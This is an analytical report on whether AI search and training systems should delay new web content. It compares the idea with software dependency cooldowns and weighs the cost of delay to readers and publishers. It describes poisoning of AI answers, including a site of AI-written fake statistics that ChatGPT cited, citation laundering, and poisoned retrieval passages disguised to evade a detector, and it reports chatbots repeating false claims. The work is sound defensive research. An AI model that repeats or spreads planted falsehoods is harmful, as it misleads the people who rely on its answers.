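Cooldowns have spread quickly. Nesbitt counts five JavaScript package managers that added one in the six months to February 2026, and the main Python installers now have one too. At first, developers had to switch the feature on, but the JavaScript package manager pnpm now waits 24 hours by default, and Dependabot, a GitHub tool that proposes updates, waits three days. The code editor VS Code delays automatic updates to its extensions by two hours, while the security company Snyk holds its automatic upgrades for 21 days and doesn't let users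 change that.

Adoption isn't evidence that cooldowns work, because people may want them for other reasons. *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (2026) reports that GitHub also promoted Dependabot's cooldown feature as a way to reduce update notices.

The new defaults test the free-rider objection. If early victims had been detecting most attacks, attacks should go unnoticed for longer as fewer people install new releases immediately. At the end of August 2026, Semgrep's *Feeling the heat from Malicious Packages* still reported that many attacks come to light within hours or days. That is mildly reassuring, but Semgrep is another security vendor, and the statement doesn't compare detection times before and after the defaults changed.

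#### Urgent fixes

A cooldown can also delay the fix for a known security hole, so most tools have a way around it. Dependabot's security updates skip the wait, and Dependabot makes two package managers ignore their own minimum age for those updates. Hex, the package manager for the Elixir language, lifts the wait automatically if the installed version has a published security warning. Cargo, the package manager for Rust, is testing a design in which the user must request the exact new version by number.

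Attackers could also exploit each of these exceptions. insanitybit points out that an attacker could present a malicious release as an urgent fix, which would make people install it faster than usual. Cargo's design limits this somewhat because a person has to make the choice, but someone in a hurry can still choose wrongly.

### Why false claims are harder to spot

A scanner can often detect malicious code by what it does. For example, it can flag a date-formatting package that starts reading passwords and sending them to an unfamiliar server, without checking whether the package formats dates correctly. Scanners can also compare the finished package with its public source code.

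A false sentence usually looks like a true one. "Companies in Peru spend 14% of their marketing budgets on video" reads the same whether it is true, false or a guess. To check it, a reviewer has to find out who measured the figure and how, and there may be no reliable figure to compare it with. A scanner can flag a missing source, but many accurate pages don't cite one either.

There is also less money in finding false claims than in finding malware. Companies pay for malware scanning because an attack can cost them a lot of money, but nobody sells a comparable service for checking every new page on an obscure topic. When someone does expose a false claim, no registry can withdraw it for everyone.

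Debunking doesn't reliably reach AI systems either. Full Fact (2026) asked several chatbots about fake content and false claims, and got misinformation both before and after publishing its own articles about them. Fact-checkers in Armenia exposed fake videos in which foreign rock stars criticised the prime minister, Nikol Pashinyan. Months later, Hovhannisyan, Vardanyan and Grigoryan (2026) reported in *How AI models have become a new tool for disinformation in Armenia* that four chatbots had answered "yes" in 11 of 24 responses when asked whether internationally known artists had criticised him. The question was broad, so some of those answers may have been unrelated to the videos. In one, Claude named Serj Tankian of System of a Down, though the fact-checkers found no such criticism from him.

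### A website of made-up statistics

A 2026 experiment shows how long unchecked claims can stay in use. In March, Metehan Yesilyurt, a researcher at Peec AI, registered a new domain, StateGlobe, and filled it with tens of thousands of AI-written pages of unchecked statistics about marketing and web technology in 200 countries.

Yesilyurt reported the results in October on Peec AI's blog, in *Publish stats, get cited*, and gave a more personal account in *Mon expérience GEO s'est échappée du bac à sable* (2026). Over 30 days, about seven months after the launch, ChatGPT opened pages on the site roughly 72,000 times while answering questions. The made-up figures also appeared in an academic paper, an Indian business publication and an investment research note from Qatar's largest financial group. More than 330 other domains, including Shopify's and DHL's, linked to the site.

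Peec AI has a commercial interest in these results because it sells tools that help companies appear in AI answers. Landwehr (2025), in *How to get the most out of sources in Peec AI*, tells customers that they need to get mentioned on the sites AI models cite. Cornelißen (2026), in *Erfundene Zahlen, und ChatGPT zitierte sie*, adds that outsiders can't verify the measurements, that Yesilyurt studied only ChatGPT, and that the blog post doesn't identify the paper or the financial group.

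The accounts also disagree on the site's size and cost. The launch post, *I Built a 60,000-Page AI Website for $10* (2026), gives 60,000 pages and an AI bill of about $10, while the October account gives 50,000 and about $50. Yesilyurt now calls every figure on the site deliberately false, but the launch post says the AI model had to project from industry trends, so a few may be roughly right by accident. ChatGPT can also open a page without using it, so the 72,000 page openings can't be counted as false answers.

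Even so, the site is a good test of what waiting alone can do. OpenAI's training crawler arrived within minutes of the launch, so OpenAI could have known the site's age almost exactly. A probation period of a week, 90 days or six months would have ended before October. Unless someone had examined the site during that period, OpenAI would have released its content from probation.

Human visitors could have found the problem in seconds, because the homepage had a notice that AI had written the site. Yesilyurt deliberately hid the notice from crawlers. But few humans visited, and bots made about 98% of all requests, according to the launch post.

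Few ChatGPT users visited the site themselves. Cornelißen reports just over 10,000 visits from ChatGPT since March, or about 1,400 a month. ChatGPT opened the site's pages 72,000 times in the latest month, so there was roughly one visit for every 50 openings. The two figures come from different measuring tools, so the ratio is rough. But it suggests that readers would have serious trouble discovering the problem, because people who use AI search mostly see the answer, not the page with the clues that would make them suspicious.

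### Age that people can buy

Age rules assume that a long history is hard to get. For someone with patience or money, it often isn't.

Age rules protect breaking news better than they protect topics where people look up the same facts year after year. A forger who wants to exploit a shooting or an election has only hours, so even a one-day hold on new pages could ruin the attempt. But a made-up marketing statistic is as useful to its author in June as in March, so a three-month wait barely affects the plan.

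Software has the same weakness. ActiveState's *beyond dependency cooldowns* quotes Datadog's warning that patient attackers may delay the harmful behaviour until the wait is over. A maintainer carried out the xz attack over several years, so an age check on that person's account would have made the malicious version look more trustworthy when it appeared.

Someone who wants to avoid the wait can take over an older account or buy an older domain. The new owner gets its age without having done the work that made age a sign of trust.

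Exempting well-known publishers from a waiting period isn't safe. VS Code lets extensions from Microsoft, GitHub and OpenAI skip its two-hour delay. But in May 2026, attackers published three malicious versions of an official Microsoft package on PyPI, and those versions stayed up for about two hours. Schneider concludes that a famous brand gets a bad release removed faster but doesn't make the package safer.

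Age rules still help somewhat against these tactics because they make an attacker plan ahead or spend money. That is enough to stop careless or impulsive forgeries like the Crabtree site, but the rules are much weaker against a business that already owns hundreds of old accounts.

### Checking again after release

Some problems appear only after the first check. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) describes a demonstration in which a small program was harmless when reviewers saw it but relied on outside code that its author could change later. Reviewers could not have found the malicious code because it had not been written yet. Web pages can also change after approval, as in split-view poisoning, so a service has to check them again.

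Later checks can also catch what an early check missed. Google indexed nearly all of StateGlobe within a week, but according to Cornelißen, two Google updates soon afterwards cut its visibility sharply, and most of its pages now appear in search results only a handful of times. PPC Land's *SE Ranking study shows AI content disappears from search after 3 months* describes an earlier test in which AI-written websites appeared in search results 122,102 times in their first two months, after which their appearances fell steeply. A single check in the first month might have passed all these sites. Neither case shows that Google noticed false statements, however. It may only have recognised mass-produced pages, in which case it would not have demoted a single well-written page that contained a lie.

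Some false content has a visible pattern even when no single sentence looks wrong. A new site that publishes tens of thousands of statistics in a day is worth checking, and a reviewer who opened ten of its pages and found no source for any number would have enough reason to hold back the rest. Sonatype's *Software Dependency Cooldowns Are a Symptom, Not a Strategy* similarly recommends quarantining only the software package releases that show warning signs. Sonatype sells a product that does this, but the idea makes sense when reviewers are scarce.

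Spot checks work much less well on a mostly honest site. If one page in 100 is false, a reviewer has to check about 300 random pages to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one false page. The reviewer must then recognise it as false. Starting with the pages an AI service uses most would be more efficient. OpenAI can presumably see which sites ChatGPT opens thousands of times a month, so it could send those to a reviewer first.

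The further a claim has spread, the less a later check can undo. If ChatGPT stopped using StateGlobe tomorrow, it could still find the same numbers in the research note from Qatar or on one of the sites that repeated them, where they would look more trustworthy. Yesilyurt calls this "citation laundering". To undo it, a reviewer would have to block the original and trace the copies, some of which would be on sites that had passed every age check years ago.

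## What does a delay cost readers and honest publishers?

Even when it catches nothing, a probation period keeps accurate information from readers while that information is still useful, and it reduces the audience of honest new publishers. A delay of a few days hardly matters for a subject whose facts rarely change, but a few hours can be too long in an emergency.

### How many questions need today's pages?

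It's hard to say what share of questions to AI systems need recent information, since only the companies that run the systems see the questions. There are survey estimates of how many people get news from chatbots. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (Suzgun, Shen and colleagues, 2026) cites 2025 surveys in which about one in ten US adults did so at least sometimes. Worldwide, 7% of news consumers did so weekly, as did 15% of those under 25.

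The age of the pages that AI services cite also hints at how much a delay would affect readers. *What Do Chinese-Language Generative Search Engines Cite and Surface?* (Zhen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) put 614 questions to four Chinese platforms. Among the cited pages that had a publication date, the fitted half-life was about 39 days for highly time-sensitive questions and 68 days for less time-sensitive ones, meaning that roughly half the pages were younger than that. On that curve, holding all new pages for a month would have removed about 40% of the dated pages cited for the highly time-sensitive questions. Some of those pages may only have repeated older facts, though, so not all the answers would have become wrong.

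Suzgun and colleagues measured the loss more directly by writing multiple-choice questions from each day's BBC reporting for two weeks in February 2026 and putting them to six chatbots. On the US and Canadian questions, the chatbots scored 89% to 97% with web search and 51% to 61% without it. Grok 4 made less than one mistake a day with search and about 12 without it, out of 25 questions.

Even the lower scores are inflated, because each question had five options. If a model could answer some questions and picked at random on the rest, a score of 57% would mean it could answer only about 46% of the questions.

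A probation period would do less damage than the researchers measured, because they switched off search completely. A service with a one-week hold would still have pages more than a week old, and one that exempted large broadcasters could still answer many of these questions. The result is best read as the harm from a full quarantine with no exemptions.

In the main test, with search on, about 71% of the chatbots' errors came from failing to find a suitable page or from using a page about the same subject with different details. For example, a BBC Hindi article put Indians at 7% of the world's merchant sailors, but a model answered from an English source that put them at 10% to 12%. So if a service holds back the right page, its chatbot may answer confidently from an older page instead of saying that it doesn't know, and the reader will have no way to tell.

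Fresh pages can also protect readers from their own mistakes. When Suzgun and colleagues put false details into the questions, Grok 4 detected only 59% of them but still got 70% of the answers right, apparently because its search often found the correct facts. Delaying new pages would weaken that protection when rumours are spreading.

### An evacuation, a recall and a new law

How much a delay costs depends on when people ask. Suppose interest in a subject halves every *h* days. A delay of *W* days then misses this share of all the questions people will ever ask about it:

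share missed = 1 − 2^(−*W*/*h*)

The half-lives in this table are invented, but the differences between the rows would survive quite large changes to them.

| New information | Interest halves every | Missed with a one-hour delay | One day | One week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An evacuation order | 6 hours | 11% | 94% | almost 100% |
| A product recall | 2 weeks | 0.2% | 5% | 29% |
| A changed law | 6 months | under 0.1% | 0.4% | 3% |

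A one-day hold makes a service nearly useless for the evacuation, while the same hold barely affects questions about the law.

The percentages don't measure how serious each missed question is. Missing a recall may be worse than the percentages suggest, because many older web pages recommend the product. During the hold, a parent who asks whether a recalled car seat is safe could get a favorable summary of last year's reviews.

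When a law changes, the harm from a delay depends largely on how much notice people get. If a government publishes a new tax rule two months before it takes effect, a week's delay harms almost nobody. If a court strikes down a rule overnight, every older page about it is wrong by morning, and someone who follows an AI answer based on those pages could miss a deadline or break the law.

### NewsGuard's audits

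The best-known evidence on the choice between answering and staying silent comes from NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites. In its audits, analysts choose ten false claims spreading online and ask each chatbot about each claim in three ways. One prompt is neutral, one assumes the claim is true, and one is written as if by a "malign actor" trying to produce misinformation. The analysts record whether the chatbot repeated the claim, debunked it or gave no real answer.

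In NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025), ten chatbots repeated the false claims they were tested on 35% of the time in August 2025, up from 18% a year earlier. Over the same year, the share of non-responses fell from 31% to zero. NewsGuard calls this a structural trade-off, in which the chatbots gained live web search and stopped declining to answer.

Correct answers also became more common, which the headline leaves out. NewsGuard (2025) gives a broader failure rate that counts non-responses as failures, and it fell from 49% to 35%. Successful debunks must therefore have risen from 51% to 65%. In effect, the 31 percentage points of non-responses that disappeared became 14 points of correct answers and 17 points of false ones.

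Whether that was a good trade depends on how much worse a false answer is than no answer. If no answer does the reader 1 unit of harm and a false answer does *c* units, then the total harm per 100 prompts was 31 + 18*c* in 2024 and 35*c* in 2025. The two are equal when *c* is about 1.8, so anyone who thinks a false answer is at least twice as bad as no answer should prefer the 2024 chatbots, at least for prompts like these.

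But that threshold depends heavily on which months are compared. The first row below comes from MediaPost's *NewsGuard Launches Monitor To Measure AI-Powered Misinformation*, the June figures from NewsGuard (2025), and the July figures from NewsGuard's *July 2025 — AI False Claim Monitor* (2025).

| Audit | Repeated the claim | No answer | Debunked it |
|---|---|---|---|
| First monthly audit, 2024 | 30% | 29% | 41% |
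| August 2024 | 18% | 31% | 51% |
| June 2025 | 28% | 12% | 60% |
| July 2025 | 20% | 5% | 75% |
| August 2025 | 35% | 0% | 65% |

If the first audit is the baseline, the false rate rose only from 30% to 35%, and *c* would have to be almost 6 before the older chatbots did better. The rate also jumped by 15 points between July and August 2025. With only ten claims a month, one unusually convincing hoax can move the average a lot.

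Live search also does not have to produce a high rate of false claims. The Decoder reports that in August 2025 Claude repeated the false claims 10% of the time and Gemini about 17%. Perplexity, which had debunked everything a year earlier, repeated them almost half the time.

The audits became quarterly in 2026. NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor — January 2026* (2026) reports that 11 chatbots repeated false claims just over 28% of the time. That rate is lower than in August 2025 and the same as in June 2025, so the results don't show much of a trend.

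An August 2026 audit shows more clearly how a chatbot's silence can harm readers. In *As Chinese AI Models Gain Popularity in the West*, Lin and Blachez (2026) tested chatbots on false pro-China claims. Seven Chinese chatbots failed to debunk the claims 53% of the time, compared with 24% for ten Western ones, mainly because the Chinese chatbots often declined to answer. A reader who has already heard a false claim then gets no correction.

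#### What the prompts can't measure

Every prompt in these audits is based on a false claim, so the 35% is not the error rate for ordinary questions about the news. A third of the prompts are deliberate attempts to produce misinformation. NewsGuard's *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology* defends including them because some people use chatbots this way. That is fair, but the results from those prompts are about misuse, not misled readers.

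The bigger problem with using the audits to judge a delay is that they include no true claims. A chatbot that called every surprising new story false would get a perfect score, although it would be useless during a real emergency. The audits can therefore show what a delay might prevent, but not the harm it would do. Suzgun and colleagues' main test has the opposite gap because it covers only real news.

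NewsGuard also sells data to AI companies and runs its own news chatbot, so it benefits when other chatbots seem unreliable. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) reports more reassuring results from an experiment run with NewsGuard. Six chatbots debunked false narratives from Russia, China and Iran about three-quarters of the time, and they left readers with only the false version less often than ordinary search results did. Google objected that the questions tested are rare and don't represent normal use. If a delay makes a chatbot useless for news and its users go back to a search engine, some of them may be worse informed.

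### Publishers without a record

Most trust tiers would admit an established broadcaster at once and hold back an unknown site, which is hard on new local outlets. Suppose a town's newspaper closes, and one of its former reporters starts a website and discovers that the water supply is contaminated. An age rule would keep the story out of AI services for a week, and a rule that requires corroboration may keep it out for much longer, because no other reporter covers the town.

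Independent researchers and witnesses have the same problem. A witness to an accident often has an ordinary social media account and no history of reporting. AI services would pick up what the witness saw only after an established outlet had repeated it, and they would cite that outlet.

NewsGuard's chatbot applies a very strict tier, drawing only from 12,000 publishers that the company's journalists have vetted. Sites outside the list are in effect quarantined until NewsGuard reviews them, rather than for a fixed number of days.

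#### Do AI citations already favour established outlets?

AI systems' citations seem to be concentrated on fewer news outlets than web traffic is. *Who Owns Digital News, and Who Gets Cited* (Carragher, 2026) compared citations from seven AI systems with the outlets' web traffic, using the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, which is the sum of the squares of the outlets' percentage shares. Ten equal outlets score 1,000 and five score 2,000, so doubling the score is like halving the number of equal competitors. Citations scored 1.23 to 2.08 times as high as traffic, depending on the system.

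Carragher built the dataset from outlets with Wikipedia or Wikidata entries, which a month-old site is unlikely to have. The study therefore shows how AI systems divide citations among outlets that already have some standing. It probably leaves out most of the publishers a probation period would affect.

Other research, however, suggests that AI search uses less popular sites more than ordinary search does. *Characterizing Web Search in The Age of Generative AI* (2025) found that 81% to 86% of the sites cited by AI search tools, depending on the tool, were among the million most popular, compared with 89% for ordinary Google results. *How Generative AI Disrupts Search* (2026) also found that Google's AI Overviews used more sites from outside the top 100,000 than its ordinary search did.

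*Synthetic Sources?* (2026) describes a small group of sites that AI search cites repeatedly and a very long list of sites that it hardly ever cites. A small site may therefore appear once but is unlikely to appear regularly.

None of these studies sorted sources by age, and a small site may be 20 years old. Settling the question would require knowing the share of citations that go to sites less than, say, three months old.

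Search matters more to newcomers than to famous brands. Chen and Koudas found that 46% of ChatGPT's brand mentions had no supporting page, so the model was presumably naming those brands from memory. In a second market, of small software companies that the models had learned little about, a company held a stable place in the answers only when search found evidence about it. If publishers are like brands in this respect, a delay would remove unknown publishers from the answers but not famous ones.

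The harm may be temporary. Chen and Koudas also found that the set of cited pages changes steadily over a few weeks, which suggests that a useful guide to repairing bicycles could miss its first week and still do well. A local news story usually can't recover from the same delay, because people have stopped asking about it by then.

#### Small languages

AI services are already less accurate in some languages. In Suzgun and colleagues' test, accuracy was 79% for Hindi and 89% to 91% for the other five languages. Models answering Hindi questions cited English Wikipedia more often than any Hindi news outlet, and many of their failures involved village-level events or local officials. Part of the gap may be due to the researchers sending every question from the United States.

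A trust tier based on links, fame or past citations would probably widen this gap, because a good Hindi outlet has fewer chances to gain them. It could also remove corrections that exist nowhere else. Mike Caulfield, a digital literacy expert, told NPR about cases where an AI chatbot found the only debunking of a conspiracy theory, which was in Turkish.

### When the correction has to wait

If a service holds every new page for the same length of time, it also delays corrections, so the hold may not reduce errors at all.

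Holding each page separately for the same length of time delays corrections as well as errors. After the Boston bombing, CNN falsely reported an arrest at 1:45pm, and the police denied it at 2:33pm. Without a hold, an AI search service could have repeated the error for 48 minutes. With a one-hour hold on each page, the service would release the arrest report at 2:45pm and the denial at 3:33pm. It would still be wrong for 48 minutes, starting 12 minutes after the police denial.

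Trust tiers can make this worse. If the service exempted CNN but held the denial for an hour, the error would last from 1:45pm to 3:33pm. A sensible service would also exempt the police, but corrections often come from people without special standing. Nathan Ruser exposed the Crabtree forgery in a post on X, where the forgery was spreading.

Even a well-known company can struggle to correct a false story about itself. In June 2025 established outlets repeated a false claim about the cargo airline Cargolux, and NewsGuard found that their reports drowned out the denial on the airline's website. A tier that favours news organisations over company websites would have given the false claim priority over the denial.

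A probation period can also delay retraction notices. When a journal withdraws a study, the notice is a day old, but the original paper may be years old and long past any probation period. A rule based on age would let AI systems keep relying on the paper while the notice was held.

Corrections seem to improve AI answers. NewsGuard warns that anyone who repeats its tests weeks later will probably get different results, partly because chatbots start to cite new debunks and better reporting. Researchers quoted by NPR also found that including fact-checks in a model's training data may greatly improve its answers. Much of the benefit of waiting comes from what other people publish in the meantime, and a service gets that benefit only if it reads the new material.

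Exempting the main fact-checkers from the delay would help. Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* found that chatbots asked to check claims cited PolitiFact most, followed by outlets such as the Associated Press and CNN. But the claims all came from PolitiFact, so this is little evidence about errors that no large fact-checker has noticed.

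### How a hold can keep a data void open

A data void closes when reliable pages fill it. If a service holds those pages back, the void stays open until the hold ends, and any false page that isn't subject to the hold has no reliable pages competing with it.

Guerra and colleagues open their paper with an invented example, a parent who asks whether a supplement called Ulvexa is safe for a child. The only pages about it come from people who want to sell it. Suppose those pages are two months old when a local doctor publishes the first warning. A one-week hold on new pages would protect the sellers, because their pages have already passed probation and the parent would see only those for another week.

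The same thing can happen with news. A forger may post on an old account or an established platform, which most age rules let through, while the first accurate report may come from a new site run by people at the scene. Morgan Wack found in a working paper, described by NPR, that AI tools give inaccurate information more often when questionable sources are plentiful and reliable ones are scarce. A hold that delays a larger share of the reliable pages than of the questionable ones would push a topic towards that imbalance.

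### Are the costs worth paying?

One reason to accept a delay is that most readers would barely notice it. AI systems would still receive coverage from established outlets, which report most big stories within hours. Publishers on new, obscure websites would lose the most, but AI search already tends to ignore them for weeks, so an official delay of a few days might change almost nothing for them.

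On this view, the harm from a delay is also limited, because an honest page loses a known number of days, while a false claim is hard to withdraw once it has spread to other sites. Publishing junk has also become very cheap. Columbia Journalism Review's *Is My Chatbot Poisoned by Disinformation?* describes a fake American think tank that put out a hundred "reports" in nine days, 73 of them within two days, in an Israeli-funded effort to influence chatbots. No honest research group needs a chatbot to read a hundred of its reports in the week they appear, so the public loses very little when such a site has to wait.

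The argument against a delay is that its harms are certain and fall on the wrong people. It holds back every honest newcomer but not a forger with an old account. Readers in large cities with several newspapers hardly notice, but those in small towns, or those who speak a language with few established outlets, may lose their only source. Newcomers already wait for a crawler to find their pages, and if the hold begins only then, it adds to that wait instead of replacing it.

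In a country where the government runs the biggest broadcasters, exempting established publishers based on size and age would let official propaganda through immediately and delay a new site run by exiled journalists. Carragher's results suggest that AI systems already favour a country's state-controlled media when people write to them in that country's language. Governments could also press a company that can delay unknown publishers to delay particular ones.

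The case for a delay is stronger for product advice, statistics and policy papers, where a few days rarely matter and people have a large incentive to plant content. The case against a delay is stronger for emergencies and local news. A single delay for all new content would be too short for the first group and too long for the second.

### Quarantine, down-ranking and labels

Quarantine causes many of the worst harms because it removes a page completely. Milder treatments avoid some of these harms, though down-ranking avoids fewer than it seems to.

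| Cost | Quarantine | Down-ranking | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| New facts are missing from answers | yes | yes, if enough older pages rank higher | no |
| Corrections arrive late | yes | often, because older pages repeat the error | no |
| A data void stays open longer | yes | only slightly, because few other pages compete | no |
| Honest newcomers lose readers | all of them, until release | most of them on busy topics | some, if the label puts people off |

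On a busy topic, down-ranking a new page has almost the same effect as quarantining it. Chen and Koudas found that AI search engines cite mostly from the top of their own rankings, so a recall notice ranked 40th, below years of favourable reviews, would be unlikely to be cited. In a data void, where there are few competing pages, the same notice would still be cited, but so would a forgery. Down-ranking therefore does the least harm to honest publishers on topics where it also gives readers the least protection.

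Labels let both the news and the correction through, so they don't create or prolong a void. Their main drawback for readers is that a warning may come too late in the answer to help. When NPR asked Meta AI about a false story concerning Ukrainian soldiers in France, the chatbot first attributed the story to the magazine *Le Point*, which had never published it. It didn't mention until the sixth paragraph that it couldn't find official confirmation.

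A label is unfair to an honest newcomer, but the site can survive it because people can still find it, check its reporting and link to it, which is how it builds a track record. A quarantined site has to build that record without any readers from AI search.

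## How long should content wait, and which content should be exempt?

A new page should wait only while the wait prevents more harm than it causes. A page of reference facts can wait a day or longer, but a breaking report should often wait almost no time, unless it comes from a kind of source that publishes a lot of false material. Training data can usually wait for weeks. Exemptions should depend on how accurate a source was when checked, not on its age or popularity, which people can buy.

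### What a longer wait gains and costs

A simple model, meant only as an illustration, shows what the choice depends on. If a service holds every new item for a time *T*, its average loss per item is

loss(*T*) = *q* × *h* × (1 − *F*(*T*)) + (1 − *q*) × *v* × *L*(*T*)

The first part is the harm from manipulation that gets through. The share of new items that are manipulative is *q*, the harm each does after release is *h*, and the share of manipulation that somebody has caught by time *T* is *F*(*T*). The second part is what readers lose from honest items. An honest item is worth *v* if the service uses it immediately, and *L*(*T*) is the share of that value lost by time *T*.

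Extending the wait is worthwhile if the extra manipulation caught, multiplied by *q* × *h*, exceeds the extra value lost, multiplied by (1 − *q*) × *v*.

For example, let *F* rise from 0.5 at five minutes to 0.9 at one day, as in the English Wikipedia data on undone edits. The other values are assumptions: one item in 100 is manipulative (*q* = 0.01), and releasing it does 50 times as much harm as releasing an honest item does good (*h* = 50, *v* = 1).

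- After five minutes, the remaining harm is 0.01 × 50 × 0.5 = 0.25 per item.
- After one day, it is 0.01 × 50 × 0.1 = 0.05.

The longer wait saves 0.20. Since 99% of items are honest, the wait is worthwhile only if those items lose less than about 20% of their value in the meantime.

A reference fact easily passes that test. If interest in it halves every six months, it loses 0.4% of its value during a day's wait, so the service gains almost the full 0.20. If interest in a breaking report halves every six hours, it loses 94% of its value in that day, and the service ends up about 0.7 worse off. A day's wait breaks even when interest halves every three days.

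In the model, a forgery does the same harm whenever it gets out, although interest in a fake news story also fades with time. Correcting this would not justify a one-day wait for breaking news. The manipulation that remains after a five-minute wait does only 0.25 of harm in total, so waiting longer could prevent at most that much.

#### Which sources could skip the wait?

The example uses the same *q* for every source, but *q* may be far higher for websites less than a day old than for national broadcasters. The table keeps the other assumptions unchanged and shows how large *q* must be before waiting a day is better than waiting five minutes.

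| New information | Interest halves every | A day's wait pays if the manipulative share is above |
|---|---|---|
| Breaking report | 6 hours | about 4% |
| Product recall | 2 weeks | about 0.2% |
| Reference fact | 6 months | about 0.02% |

During a mass shooting, perhaps one in ten reports on day-old websites is a forgery. The basic case for trust tiers is that these reports should wait, even though they are news, while a broadcaster's reports should not have to.

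There is little reason to exempt any source of reference facts from the waiting period. To qualify, a source would need to publish fewer than one manipulative item in 5,000, and proving that would mean checking about 15,000 of its items and finding none that were manipulative. Few publishers could provide that many, and a day's delay does them little harm anyway.

#### When hidden content is harder to catch

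These results assume that hiding an item doesn't slow its discovery. If it does, as critics of software cooldowns fear, *F* will rise more slowly.

If *F* reaches only 0.6 after a day, the wait saves 0.05 instead of 0.20, so it is worthwhile only for subjects in which interest takes about two weeks or more to halve. If *F* stays at 0.5, the wait saves nothing.

Holding an honest page can also do more harm than the loss of that page alone, because an older page may take its place. *Stale-Document Poisoning* reports that, when models had answered correctly without any documents, outdated evidence reversed 30% of a Llama model's answers and 37% of a Qwen model's. The rates rose to 66% and 75% when the models were instructed to follow the document. A service that holds a page about a changed fact should therefore consider warning readers that a newer, unchecked report exists.

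### Five designs on the same cases

The table applies five designs to cases from earlier sections: the Crabtree forgery, 7News's correct report, the imagined local site's story about contaminated water, the paid posts about an invented imaging method, and StateGlobe's made-up statistics. It assumes nobody reviews the last two while they wait.

| Design | Crabtree article | 7News report | Local water story | Paid posts on old accounts | StateGlobe |
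|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything waits a day | probably stopped | a day late | a day late | used after a day | used after a day |
| Tiers: only new sites wait, for a week | probably stopped | used immediately | a week late | used immediately | used after a week |
| Release on corroboration | stopped | used once another outlet confirms it | perhaps never used | used if copies count as support | used if copies count as support |
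| Immediate use with a label | used with a warning | used, perhaps with a warning | used with a warning | used with a warning if the rule covers old accounts | used with a warning |
| Stricter rules for high-stakes questions | stopped | used once another outlet confirms it | perhaps never used | probably held | used immediately |

A single fixed delay is the easiest design to run, but it ignores how quickly a subject changes. Fixed freshness rules, which apply to old pages rather than new ones, have the same problem, since one threshold can be too strict for some subjects and too loose for others. In *From Ranked Documents to Reliable Contexts*, Zhong, Cai and colleagues (2026) replaced such rules in an AI search system at Baidu with an estimate, for each question, of when a page's information would expire. The share of answers that passed an automatic quality check rose by 3.0 percentage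 points.

A page's age can also differ from the age of the information on it. In one of Zhong and colleagues' examples, a page from August 2026 named the skier Eileen Gu as an ambassador for Luckin Coffee, which had been true in 2021, while a page from 2024 gave the current answer. A probation period measured from a page's publication date would treat the 2021 information as new.

Trust tiers work best on the first two cases and badly on the paid posts. Many doubtful sites are also too old for a probation period to catch. *CRED-1* (2026), a dataset of domains for automatic misinformation warnings, gives registration dates for 2,325 of its domains. Their median age was 14 years, and the youngest was almost a year old. Such a list will miss sites that appeared last week, so it can't show how many new sites are unreliable.

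Content can be held until other sources corroborate it, with no fixed deadline, but copies of a claim can be mistaken for corroboration. Zhong and colleagues report that their own system failed in this way. Many web pages attributed an opinion about Wuyi University to Zhang Xuefeng, a Chinese education influencer, and the claim checker treated the repetition as confirmation, though no verifiable statement supported the attribution.

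A label barely reduces the value of honest items. In the model, immediate use without a label causes 0.5 units of harm per item. If a label halved that, the loss would be 0.25, about the same as for a five-minute hold and much less than the 0.98 from holding a breaking report for a day. Whether labels would halve the harm is unknown.

High stakes can raise *v* as well as *h*, so they don't always justify stricter rules. People can die because a service repeats a false evacuation order or because it leaves out a real one. A strict rule makes sense where a false answer is much worse than no answer, as with an accusation against a named person or praise for an unfamiliar medical treatment. A warning about drinking water needs different handling. The service could report it immediately, say who is making the claim, and tell the reader how to check with the water company.

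A combination would work better than any of the five alone. The source's tier would determine whether a page waits, and the type of claim would determine what releases it. The paid posts would still be a problem, because somebody has to notice that one vendor wrote them all.

### Training data can wait longer

A developer building a model for release in six months loses very little by leaving out last week's pages. Suppose a month's wait reduces an honest page's training value by 1%. With *q* × *h* still at 0.5, the wait is worthwhile if it raises the share of manipulation caught by 2 percentage points.

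Wikipedia would probably meet that target. Of the reverted edits across Wikimedia's wikis, editors undid 15% between two and 30 days after they were made. Many of those late reversions had nothing to do with bad content, but even if only a fifth of them removed bad content, the gain would be 3 percentage points. *h* is probably also higher for training than for search, because developers can't easily remove a falsehood that a model has learned.

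Search and training therefore need separate waiting periods, even if one crawler collects pages for both. A service might release a news report to search after ten minutes and keep it out of the training corpus for a month. After that month, the developer should use the corrected version of the report, or drop it if the publisher withdrew it.

The developer can also be stricter about unchecked pages in training than in search. One missing page rarely matters in a corpus of billions, but it may have been the only search result that answered somebody's question. Small languages are an exception because they have much less text to spare.

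For training, hardly any source needs an exemption from the wait. Even a trusted news agency publishes corrections, and a month gives the developer time to collect them.

### Defences that researchers have tested

The closest test of a probation period was on a scale of seconds. In *Bounded Provisional Visibility*, Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) built a system that makes a new document searchable immediately and hides it if a checker hasn't approved it by a deadline. If the checker approves it later, the document becomes searchable again.

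They added six poisoned passages to a collection of 600 newsgroup posts and made the checker fall several seconds behind. They then counted how often searches returned a poisoned passage:

| Rule | Poisoned results (median of five runs) |
|---|---|
| No checking | 49 |
| Show immediately, remove after a failed check | 34 |
| Show immediately, hide after one second without approval | 7 |
| Check first, then show | 0 |

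Checking documents before they appeared stopped all the dishonest ones but delayed honest ones by 6.3 seconds. With the deadline, honest documents appeared within three milliseconds, but none were checked in time, so they all disappeared, typically for about five seconds. When the checker kept up with new documents, the deadline made no difference.

A similar rule might suit breaking news, on a scale of hours. A service could label a new report and use it for an hour, then withdraw it if nobody had confirmed it. This fits evidence from newsrooms that a popular rumour becomes more doubtful the longer it goes unconfirmed. It would also give early readers a chance to spot a forgery, which a quarantine does not.

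#### What a real checker changes

The checker in that test never made a mistake. When Xu and colleagues replaced it with a real detector, it caught 125 of 128 poisoned passages that followed a familiar pattern, but only 4 of 64 that were disguised with a natural-sounding ending. It also wrongly refused 65 of 320 unpoisoned documents. Poisoned passages that it approved stayed visible because the deadline no longer applied to them.

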